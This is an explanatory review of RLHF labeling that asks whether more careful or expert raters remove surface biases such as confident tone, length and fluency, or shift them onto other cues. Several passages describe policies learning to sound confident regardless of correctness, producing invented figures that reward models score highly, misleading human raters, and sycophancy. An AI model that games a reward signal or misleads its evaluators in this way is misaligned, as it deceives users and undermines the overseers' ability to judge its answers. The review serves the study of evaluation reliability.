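# Do More Careful or Expert Labels Remove Surface Biases in AI Training, or Relocate Them?

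## What it means to remove a surface bias or to relocate it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the standard steps in turning a language model, which at first can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers questions. People compare the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind they picked. But people can pick a long, confident or neatly laid out answer over one with better substance, and a model trained on their choices learns to produce that length, confidence and layout. An obvious remedy is to collect better judgments by giving raters more time, hiring people who know the subject, asking for written reasons, or providing critiques or checklists. This may remove the bias, or it may shift the bias to a feature of the answer that is harder to spot.

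### From a verdict to a trained model

A rater reads a question and two answers and gives a verdict on which answer is better. The label is the record of that verdict in the dataset, usually without the rater's reasons. Developers then train a reward model on a large set of labels. The reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. Finally, the policy, which is the language model developers want to improve, writes answers to a set of questions. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most implementations also subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from the model it started as.

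Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats these steps as the standard recipe and describes later developments. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now also train on the result of the check. They use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to check that way. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy on the labels themselves, but the policy still learns whatever the labels favour. AI models now produce many of the preference labels too, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

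The reward model exists because human judgments are expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much to pay a person to score. The researchers fitted a reward function to a small number of human comparisons and used it to score the rest. A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had described the general approach, which is to consult the true objective rarely and an easily measured approximation often. In its example, a cleaning robot's true reward is a detailed human evaluation of the room. Asking a person "is the room clean?" approximates that evaluation fairly well. Checking for visible dirt is easier still, but it also rewards the robot for sweeping dirt under the rug.

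Careful verdicts cost more, which makes this condensation more necessary. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback among the problems that no version of RLHF can fully escape. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) expects the same of future systems. Even if people could reliably decide whether an AI system's action is acceptable, doing so for every action would cost too much, so they would have to use a cheaper AI judge that is less accurate than the process it replaces.

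*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it in practice takes experts, often several, with no time limit. The human reward is what individual raters give under time pressure. The proxy reward is the number that the reward model computes. Better labels bring the human reward closer to the oracle reward, but they don't directly reduce the gap between the human reward and the proxy reward, where a bias can also enter.

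### What makes a feature a surface cue

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that can sway a verdict without making the answer better. *SteerRM* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, lists length, verbosity, politeness and formatting. Other surface cues are a confident tone and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives the example of someone asking for the fastest way to become an electrician in the United States. One answer names the school diploma, the apprenticeship of four to five years and the licensing exam. The other uses numbered lists with sub-points and suggests a degree in electrical engineering, which is not the fastest route. A reward model that is too sensitive to formatting might still score the second answer higher.

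Whether a feature is a surface cue depends on the question. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so there the numbering is part of the answer's quality. Lambert makes a similar point about tone. To someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, a warm answer may be more helpful than a curt one with the same advice. The practical test is to change only the feature and ask whether the reader is any better off. If the reader isn't, but the verdict on the answer changes, then the verdict was based on a surface cue.

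Confidence is the hardest cue to deal with because it often goes with being right. A confident answer to why summer is warmer than winter might be that Earth's orbit is an ellipse, so in summer the planet is some five million kilometres closer to the Sun and receives about 7% more sunlight. A hedged answer might be that the cause is probably the tilt of Earth's axis, which affects how high the Sun climbs and how long the days last, and that distance may matter a little, though it is hard to be sure how much. The hedged answer is right. Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. The figures in the confident answer are real, which makes it more misleading.

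A rater who does not know about January can reasonably choose the confident answer. Suppose 80% of confident answers and 60% of hedged answers are correct, independently of each other. The probability that only the confident answer is correct is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability that only the hedged answer is correct is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, a rater who knows nothing about the subject and always picks the confident answer is therefore right in 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%, of cases. In the other 27%, as in the question about summer, the hedged answer is correct and the rater picks the wrong one.

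Training then gradually lowers the 73%. Casper and colleagues describe the mechanism. If sounding confident and being correct go together in the model's early answers, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the policy learns to sound confident, which it can do as easily on questions it gets wrong as on those it gets right. Once it sounds confident on both, its tone carries no information about correctness, but raters who are used to relying on tone may well continue to do so.

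### Kinds of careful label

A careful label is a judgment collected with more time, training, checking or assistance than an ordinary crowd rating. An expert label is a careful label from someone who knows the subject. Studies differ considerably in whom they count as an expert, so the word means little unless you know who the raters were. Extra time, training, checking and assistance are also different interventions, which act on different causes of error.

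With more time, the rater of the two summer answers can look up when Earth is nearest the Sun, if it occurs to them to check. Training and double-checking mostly reduce carelessness and misreading of instructions. Casper and colleagues regard mistakes from haste or inattention as fixable within RLHF. They are less hopeful about answers that are hard to evaluate, where people can give poor feedback even with complete information and plenty of time. Subject knowledge addresses that difficulty only for the questions it covers. An astronomer can judge the summer answers without looking anything up, but may not be able to do the same for a question about tax law.

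Asking raters for a rationale, the written reasons for their verdict, may push them to check a claim they would otherwise have accepted. It may also lead them to write tidy reasons for a choice they had already made based on tone. The reasons help later stages only if the training uses them, and Casper and colleagues note that it is difficult to fit a reward model to free-form language feedback, however informative it is.

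A critique gives the rater an outside list of alleged flaws to read next to the answer. Most people would reject the confident answer after reading "This does not explain why Australia has summer in December", even if they knew no astronomy. But a critique is also persuasive text, and it can be both wrong and confidently worded.

A rubric replaces the single verdict with a weighted checklist written for one particular question. The checklist for the summer question might give most of its points for naming the tilt of the axis and a few for explaining why the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and deduct some for blaming distance from the sun. A verifier, usually another language model, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. This leaves less room for a general impression, but much of the judgment moves to whoever wrote the criteria, and the verifier takes over the rater's role.

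An expert who works slowly through a checklist differs from a crowd rater in several ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered.

### Removal, a smaller influence, or relocation

Better labels can have three different effects on a surface cue, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. The two answers in each pair are equally correct and differ in only one feature, either a confident tone or a list of references that adds nothing. Each entry is the share of verdicts that favor the answer with the feature, so 50% means the feature has no influence.

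| Labels | Confident tone | Idle references |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 70% | 55% |
| Careful labels: removal | 50% | 55% |
| Careful labels: smaller influence | 60% | 55% |
| Careful labels: relocation | 50% | 68% |

Removal means that the cue loses its influence and no other surface cue gains any. Raters may still have biases after removal; in the table, they still slightly favor references, as they did before. Relocation means that one cue loses influence while another gains it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) coined the term "reward bias substitution", also the title of their paper, for relocation in reward models. In their explanation, surface features are partly informative about quality and correlated with one another, so training pressure removed from one shifts to the others. Results can also be mixed, such as 60% for tone and 62% for references.

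Even when careful labels relocate a bias, the policy may improve on balance if those labels also track correctness much better. A correction can also go too far. Raters who have learned to distrust confidence may mark down correct answers that are stated confidently, which would put the first column at 40%. The cue then still has an influence, but in the opposite direction. Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" for a fix that lowers true quality without strengthening another cue.

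### Where relocation can happen

A bias can relocate within a rater's judgment when instructions change which cue the rater uses without supplying the fact the rater lacks. A rater who doesn't know whether Earth's orbit or its tilt causes summer, and who has been told not to go by tone, still has to choose. The next best cues are things like exact figures, references or an orderly argument, and on the summer question the exact figures point to the wrong answer. Expertise therefore looks more promising than warnings about style, at least on questions the expert can settle.

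A surface bias can also relocate during training, even when the raters make no mistakes. Suppose that astronomers label a thousand pairs correctly, and that in most pairs the correct answer also contains more exact figures, because well-informed answers tend to be specific. A reward model that scores correctness fits these labels, but one that mostly counts figures fits them almost as well. Casper and colleagues stress that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data, so a reward model can go wrong even when it is trained on correctly labeled examples. The difference will be hard to notice as long as the model scores answers like those in the dataset. But training moves the policy away from such answers and toward whatever scores well, and invented figures are easier to produce than correct explanations. Casper and colleagues write that the reward model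 tends to be inaccurate outside the answers it was trained on, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go."

The two cases need different fixes. If raters have switched to a subtler cue, they need knowledge or help relevant to that cue. If the labels are sound but don't cover the kinds of answers the policy has learned to write, more labels on the old answers may do little. Developers would need new labels on the policy's current answers, which may be harder to judge than the old ones.

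### What would count as evidence

It is easy to show that a particular cue, such as a confident tone, has lost influence. An experimenter rewrites an answer in a more confident tone without altering its content and checks whether the verdict changes. To support a claim that the bias was removed, the experimenter also has to test cues that nobody was trying to suppress and measure correctness by something other than the raters' approval. Casper and colleagues observe that developers usually evaluate reward models by human approval, the same signal used to train them, so errors in training and evaluation are correlated. Agreement among raters is weak evidence for a similar reason, since raters who all rely on references as a cue will agree with each other.

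A more direct measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct. It needs to be read alongside the share of correct answers they accept, because an evaluator who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.

Showing that careful labels relocate a bias requires measuring the same cues under ordinary and careful labels, and finding that the targeted cue's influence falls while another's rises. Finding that experts favor references shows only that experts have a bias, which non-experts may share. Testing for relocation in the policy means training two copies of the same starting model, one on each kind of label, and comparing what they write.

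Lamparth and colleagues argue that experimenters cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of test answers whether a bias was removed or relocated. They have to examine the trained policy's own answers, measuring true quality along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even this test covers only the cues it measures, so it could miss a bias that has shifted to another cue.

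## How assertive and fluent wording enters judgments of factuality

One way to make a label more careful is to replace a general question, such as "Which answer is better?", with a narrower one, such as "Does this answer contain a factual error?" Tone can still affect the narrower judgment. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers who were instructed to look facts up reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the assertive answers appear to have contained at least as many.

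### What an overall score leaves out

The researchers drew up a list of ten errors that an answer can contain:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot cannot do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency, meaning that the answer misrepresents something in the request
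- self-contradiction

One group of crowdworkers marked each answer yes or no for every error on the list. A different group scored the same answers overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 answers were human-written references and outputs from four language models of the time, and they covered news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the overall scores from the error marks. Six of the ten error types lowered the score. Refusal lowered it most, while factual error and inconsistency had much smaller weights. The four that had no effect were also the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of answers, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content. Factual error may have had a small weight because people don't mind errors much, or because they didn't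 notice them. The regression used crowdworkers' marks to decide which answers contained errors, and those marks missed most of them.

Carelessness can't fully explain why assertive and fluent wording affects raters' judgments of factuality. As an attention check, the researchers planted answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the genuine answers more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. They also agreed with each other fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check.

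The same raters, however, marked the mismatched answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. An accurate recipe is still accurate when it answers a request for a news summary, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decided early that an answer was bad and then expected to find errors of every kind in it. Psychologists call this the halo effect, where a general impression influences judgments of separate qualities.

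A halo may not explain the whole pattern. If someone asks for a description of a kettle and gets a description of a toaster, "it holds four slices" is false of the kettle, and a rater could reasonably call that a factual error. But whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request, so the contradiction marks are better evidence for a halo.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe similar blurring in evaluations of newer chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Their evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. In response to a trick question about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place, Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics. The study had only three evaluators, all from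 the research team, and no condition in which only the wording changed, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

The raters who marked errors in the Hosking study also gave overall scores, and these tracked the error marks more closely than did the scores of raters who never saw the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which people who have just looked for certain faults give them more weight. Developers who give raters a checklist presumably want this effect. But the same people supplied both the marks and the scores, so the halo effect could produce the same correlation, since someone who dislikes an answer may both score it lower and find more wrong with it.

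### Changing the tone of the answers

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model added instructions that raters couldn't see. One was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if it didn't know the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. The other two were to use short, simple words or to use long words and technical terms. A fifth condition had no added instruction, and the five conditions produced 1,500 answers in total. The raters supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. Separate groups scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

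An instruction to sound confident could also change how often the model is wrong. The researchers therefore checked 300 of the answers and used their own judgments as the "expert" standard. "Expert" here means a researcher who annotates carefully, not a specialist in the answer's subject. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
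|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found too few errors in every condition, but the shortfall depended heavily on tone. The researchers found errors at less than twice the crowd's rate in cautious answers and at eleven times the crowd's rate in assertive ones. From cautious to assertive answers, the rate at which the researchers found errors doubled, while the crowd's rate fell by more than two thirds. The researchers' rate for inconsistency also rose, from 14.6% to 19.3%, while the crowd's fell from 8.5% to 2.6%. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

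The researchers checked only about 60 answers per condition. Their percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference could be chance. The crowd's column is based on several times as many answers, so its drop from cautious to assertive answers is less likely to be chance. Even if both kinds of answer contained errors equally often, the crowd should have flagged them equally often, but it flagged the assertive ones less than a third as often.

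Unlike assertiveness, complexity hardly affected crowdworkers' factuality marks, even though complex answers tended to get higher overall scores. This hints that asking only about factuality can remove the effect of one surface cue but not another. A speaker who sounds sure is in effect vouching that a claim is true, but using long words doesn't imply this.

The guidelines told error raters to check claims using Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took under three minutes. In that time they had to read a request, which could be a whole news article, then read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error. That can't have left much time for looking things up. The experiment is therefore a fair test of narrower questions and better instructions, but not of what raters would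 do with enough time to follow those instructions.

### What the comparison cannot show

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores. Quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may come across as more assertive. The hidden instructions also changed more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, a Cohere model told to sound cautious replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% without an instruction to 24% with the cautious one. A rater who prefers an answer that gives the requested recipe is responding to its content rather than to a surface cue.

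A more basic limit is that the study uses the researchers' own marks as the truth, so it can't show whether careful annotators are also biased by tone. The real gap is larger than the table suggests if the researchers also overlooked errors in assertive answers, and smaller if they searched those answers harder because they expected to find errors there. They say that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Testing careful annotators for this bias would require answers whose errors had been established independently, as would comparing subject experts with lay raters.

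Training with RLHF may also make models sound more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had been fine-tuned on preference scores without the same reinforcement learning step. The models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The comparison does show that a model can earn a high quality score with a less assertive tone.

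### Confidence and length with less change in content

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to changing only the wording. Participants read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the main wording experiment, with 179 participants, the models wrote each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The longest versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each participant saw a question only once, in one version, and the researchers balanced the versions across questions, so a confident version was no more likely to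 come with a correct answer than a hesitant one.

Participants' estimates rose with each step in confidence, for all three models. They also rose with length, so long explanations convinced people more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. But the added text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.50. Participants reached 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

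The participants had little else to judge by. Most lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, which ranged from high-school to professional level in the multiple-choice part. On those questions, their own answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. They also had no way of knowing that the experimenters had made the model's tone uninformative.

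Confident wording can be useful when it is honest. Steyvers and colleagues selected from their data the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In these cases, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Raters who learned to ignore confidence altogether would also lose this information about accuracy.

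The models in that study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are now old. More recently, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence next to its answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine. Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62. The averages for answers marked as high-confidence and low-confidence were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence signal affected perceived accuracy about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Most of the signals were labels or percentages attached to the answer, so the result concerns stated confidence more than an assertive writing style.

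### Fluency and the feeling that something is true

Hosking and colleagues left grammar and spelling errors out of the tone experiment because the models rarely made them. Raters therefore had little chance to compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so we can't learn from the study how much fluency matters. Psychologists have studied fluency in a broader sense, as how easy a statement feels to take in. A statement can feel easy because the print is clear, the wording is simple, or the reader has met the claim before.

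Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in colors that are easy to read (blue or red) and others in colors that are harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). Students judged the easily readable statements true more often, but the effect was tiny (about 0.13 standard deviations) and may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them.

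Other kinds of fluency are closer to what a language model can vary. *Judging fast and slow* (2021) cites experiments in which people rated concrete statements as truer than abstract ones, and rhyming statements as truer than non-rhyming ones. Vogel, Silva and colleagues found that visual contrast had more influence on how attractive people found something, while repeated content had more influence on whether they thought it was true. If this carries over to AI answers, a tidy layout should raise their overall scores more than their factuality ratings.

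Repetition has the best-supported effect. People rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with about 31,000 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Relying on familiarity often makes sense because people tend to repeat true statements more than false ones, but they repeat popular misconceptions too. For example, the claim that summer is warm because Earth is closer to the Sun may sound right partly because many people have heard it before.

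*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who knew better. The second experiment mixed statements that most people could judge from general knowledge, such as "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", with obscure ones, such as "Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett". Half of each kind appeared twice. Fazio and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of how people made their judgments, and concluded that participants sometimes relied on fluency even when they had the relevant knowledge, which they called knowledge neglect.

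A labeler can therefore know a fact without using it to judge an answer. An astronomer who knows when Earth is closest to the Sun may still accept a fluent but false sentence about orbital distance while skimming the fortieth answer of the day. The experiments don't show how often that would happen. They measured shifts in ratings, not complete changes of belief, and Ye and colleagues note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. Knowing a common fact, such as which ocean is largest, is also different from having worked in a field for years.

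Raters may also gain some of this familiarity from the labeling itself. Someone who labels hundreds of answers from one model is likely to see its recurring mistakes many times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the more often a statement was repeated, the truer people thought it was. Hosking and colleagues let each crowdworker take part up to 200 times but didn't test whether the later labels were worse.

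The illusory truth effect seems to depend more on what people do when they first read a statement than on how long they take. *Judging fast and slow* found that time pressure does not increase the effect, so there is little reason to expect extra time alone to reduce it. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the size of the effect depended on the task at first exposure and on whether the statement carried a marker of its accuracy, and they suggest asking people to judge truth from the start. Raters who look for factual errors already do this, which is encouraging for factuality labels. Yet the crowdworkers in the Hosking study had the same task and still trusted assertive answers more, as one would expect when they didn't know the facts.

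## What subject expertise removes and what it leaves

The crowdworkers who trusted assertive answers were mostly judging topics they didn't know well, so an obvious improvement is to hire raters who know the subject. An expert may recognize that an impressive detail adds nothing, or may know whether the claim behind it is true. But Fazio and colleagues found that people sometimes believed repeated falsehoods they knew enough to reject, so neither benefit is certain. Most experiments on experts test only one or two cues, and resistance to one cue is weak evidence of resistance to others.

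### Impressive details from the expert's own field

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know the fact. A bad one is that people make more mistakes about others' knowledge than about their own, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans trace the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which sounds scientific but doesn't improve either explanation.

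The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts. Experts rated good explanations lower when they came with neuroscience. This could be an overcorrection, but a neuroscientist might also reasonably object to a sentence that presents a brain region as the cause.

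Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Their final model implies that the extra sentence multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 at the lowest level, made almost no difference to people with a natural science degree, and cut the odds by about 40% at the highest level. The model assumes that every step up in expertise has the same effect, so the figures for the two ends are rough. The overall pattern fits earlier research. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople, and other experiments that ruled out the extra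 length as the explanation.

Expertise nearly removes the effect of this one cue. But experts were not reliably better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants as a whole rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20. Some experts gave a 2 or 3 to a sentence that only repeated the result.

That finding is less certain than the one about neuroscience. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or academic post in the field, each rated at most four explanations, and ratings varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), whom Väth and colleagues also cite, found that experts rated good explanations 2.2 points higher than bad ones. Even so, ignoring a distraction is a different skill from judging the rest of the explanation, and an experiment that measures only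 the first would overstate experts' ability.

### Expertise and procedure in translation

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, came closer than most researchers to separating the effect of expertise from that of procedure. They chose ten sets of news translations for each of two language pairs from WMT 2020, an annual evaluation of machine translation, and included some by human translators. Crowdworkers scored every passage from 0 to 6, and six professional translators per language pair used the same scale. Another six marked each error, up to five per passage, and classed it as major or minor. The penalty was normally five points for a major error and one point for a minor error.

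The table shows how four of the translations ranked under each procedure. Ranks are out of ten, except that the original WMT evaluation ranked only nine of the Chinese–English translations.

| Translation | Original WMT raters | Crowd scores | Professional scores | Professional error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, paraphrased human translation | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German, best machine system according to professionals | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
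| Chinese–English, second human translation | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, machine system THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The most informative case is the paraphrased translation, which linguists made by rewording an existing human translation as heavily as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. Freitag and colleagues believe that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easy to compare with the original, and that professionals could see that the paraphrase was also correct. If they are right, literalness is a surface cue that influenced professionals' scores much less than crowdworkers'.

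The change came mostly from who did the scoring. Professionals who gave a single overall score ranked the translations almost exactly as those who marked errors did. They also made sharper distinctions than the crowd, with average English–German scores ranging from 3.32 to 5.16, compared with 4.85 to 5.31 for the crowd. Error marking helped mainly with finer differences, such as those between two similar systems. On individual passages, the two professional procedures agreed only moderately. The comparison is imperfect because each passage got three professional scores but only one crowd score. This mainly makes the crowd's scores noisier and wouldn't by itself favor literal translations.

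Some of the original WMT raters also had relevant expertise. The English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and they ranked the paraphrased translation last. They rated fewer passages, and not the same documents for every system, so the low rank may partly reflect which passages they saw. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anyone with a professional background will produce the professional ranking.

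A larger difficulty is that Freitag and colleagues treat professional error marking as the standard, but professional translators may share tastes, including a taste for the kind of translation that professionals write. Automatic scoring programs provide a partial check. For English–German machine translations, their average rank correlation was 0.64 with the professional error marks and 0.44 with the original WMT scores. When the researchers added human translations, the correlation with the error marks dropped to 0.12. The programs' scores therefore support the professionals' ranking of machines but not their preference for human work. The programs may be wrong about human translations, since many of them give higher scores to text that resembles a reference translation. Still, the only evidence that the professionals were right about the paraphrase is their own judgment.

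Crowd ratings may also have been more reliable when translations were worse. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowdsourced evaluation used older systems, and that their findings may not apply to better ones. Non-experts can catch obvious mistranslations, but they may miss subtle errors in fluent sentences.

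### Longer reviews and favorable verdicts

Expertise gives much less protection when the cue has nothing to do with the subject. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They took ten reviews of submitted papers and made a longer version of each by repeating the summary in other sections, copying the paper's abstract and spelling out answers the reviewer had already given to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding any new assessment of the paper.

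The 458 evaluators had reviewed other papers for the conference or overseen their reviewing as meta-reviewers, and the researchers matched them to papers close to their own work. Each received the paper and either the original short review or the padded version. On a 7-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. When one rating of each version of the same review was picked at random, the padded version's rating was higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The average difference was 0.39 points among meta-reviewers and 0.58 among reviewers, but with only 124 meta-reviewers, the two effects may well be equal.

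More specific questions didn't remove the effect. Evaluators rated four aspects of each review on 5-point scales, and padding raised the score for coverage by 0.83, constructiveness by 0.37, support for claims by 0.31 and understanding of the paper by 0.25. Coverage is the easiest to judge from appearance, because a full page looks thorough. But repeating the abstract doesn't show that a reviewer understood the paper any better, so the smaller increases look like the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues suspected in their crowdworkers.

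Noticing repetition takes no knowledge of machine learning, so it isn't surprising that such knowledge didn't help. The trial shows that length still influences experts, but it had no lay group, so it can't show whether expertise reduces that influence. Goldberg and colleagues also acknowledge that people might try harder when their ratings have real consequences, which these did not.

The same project also studied authors, who know their own papers better than any outside expert does. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated one review that recommended accepting their paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar scores from other evaluators. On average, authors rated the favorable review 1.4 points higher. They were as well placed to spot mistakes in the favorable reviews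 as in the critical ones, though they may have caught some in the critical reviews that others missed. This resembles sycophancy in AI answers, where the rater has a personal interest in what the answer concludes. A specialist grading an answer that supports their own view may also be tempted to rate it more highly.

### Knowing how to check

Judging a source also takes skills that a subject degree doesn't necessarily teach. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they evaluated live websites. Participants could leave the site and search for anything. Historians evaluate sources for a living, but mostly printed ones, and the websites were about bullying and the minimum wage. The study therefore compares two kinds of experience with sources, and doesn't test how well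 a pediatrician would judge the bullying articles.

Participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles from two organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that split off in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants could earn up to two points for describing each organization accurately. Fact-checkers averaged 2.0 for the College, historians 0.7 and students 0.16. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, five historians made no clear choice, and 60% of the students judged the College more reliable.

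Fact-checkers hardly read the College's article at first. They left the page after about half a minute on average and searched for information about the organization, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most historians stayed on the page and read closely. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the article's references as a sign of credibility. The references included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs among ten entries, so checking the list more carefully might have weakened that impression.

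The College's logo and layout impressed some historians as well as students, and students also praised the references. These results therefore don't clearly show that expertise relocates the bias from layout to references. Because nobody varied these features separately, we can't tell which had the most influence.

The minimum wage task had a similar result. All ten fact-checkers discovered that a public relations firm working for the restaurant and hotel industries was behind the website, compared with six of the ten historians and 40% of students. One historian tried to look up the site's backers, but she split its name into separate search terms and got pages of results from the organization she was investigating. But two historians worked much like fact-checkers throughout, and people can learn the method without changing fields. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added lessons on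 lateral reading to an online college nutrition course, and students then left unfamiliar sites to check them more often than before.

Unlike a website, an AI answer usually has no hidden sponsor to discover. The equivalent of lateral reading is to look up the answer's claims elsewhere rather than keep studying the answer. This is easy for the question about summer, but harder questions would need both skills, since a rater who can't tell which claim matters won't know what to look up.

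This suggests that expertise helps most when experts check what an answer claims, and less when they judge it by general impression. Translators had the original text beside each translation, so they could hardly score it without checking it against the original. The conference evaluators had to read and think about a whole paper to judge whether a review covered everything important, and it was much easier to go by how thorough the review looked.

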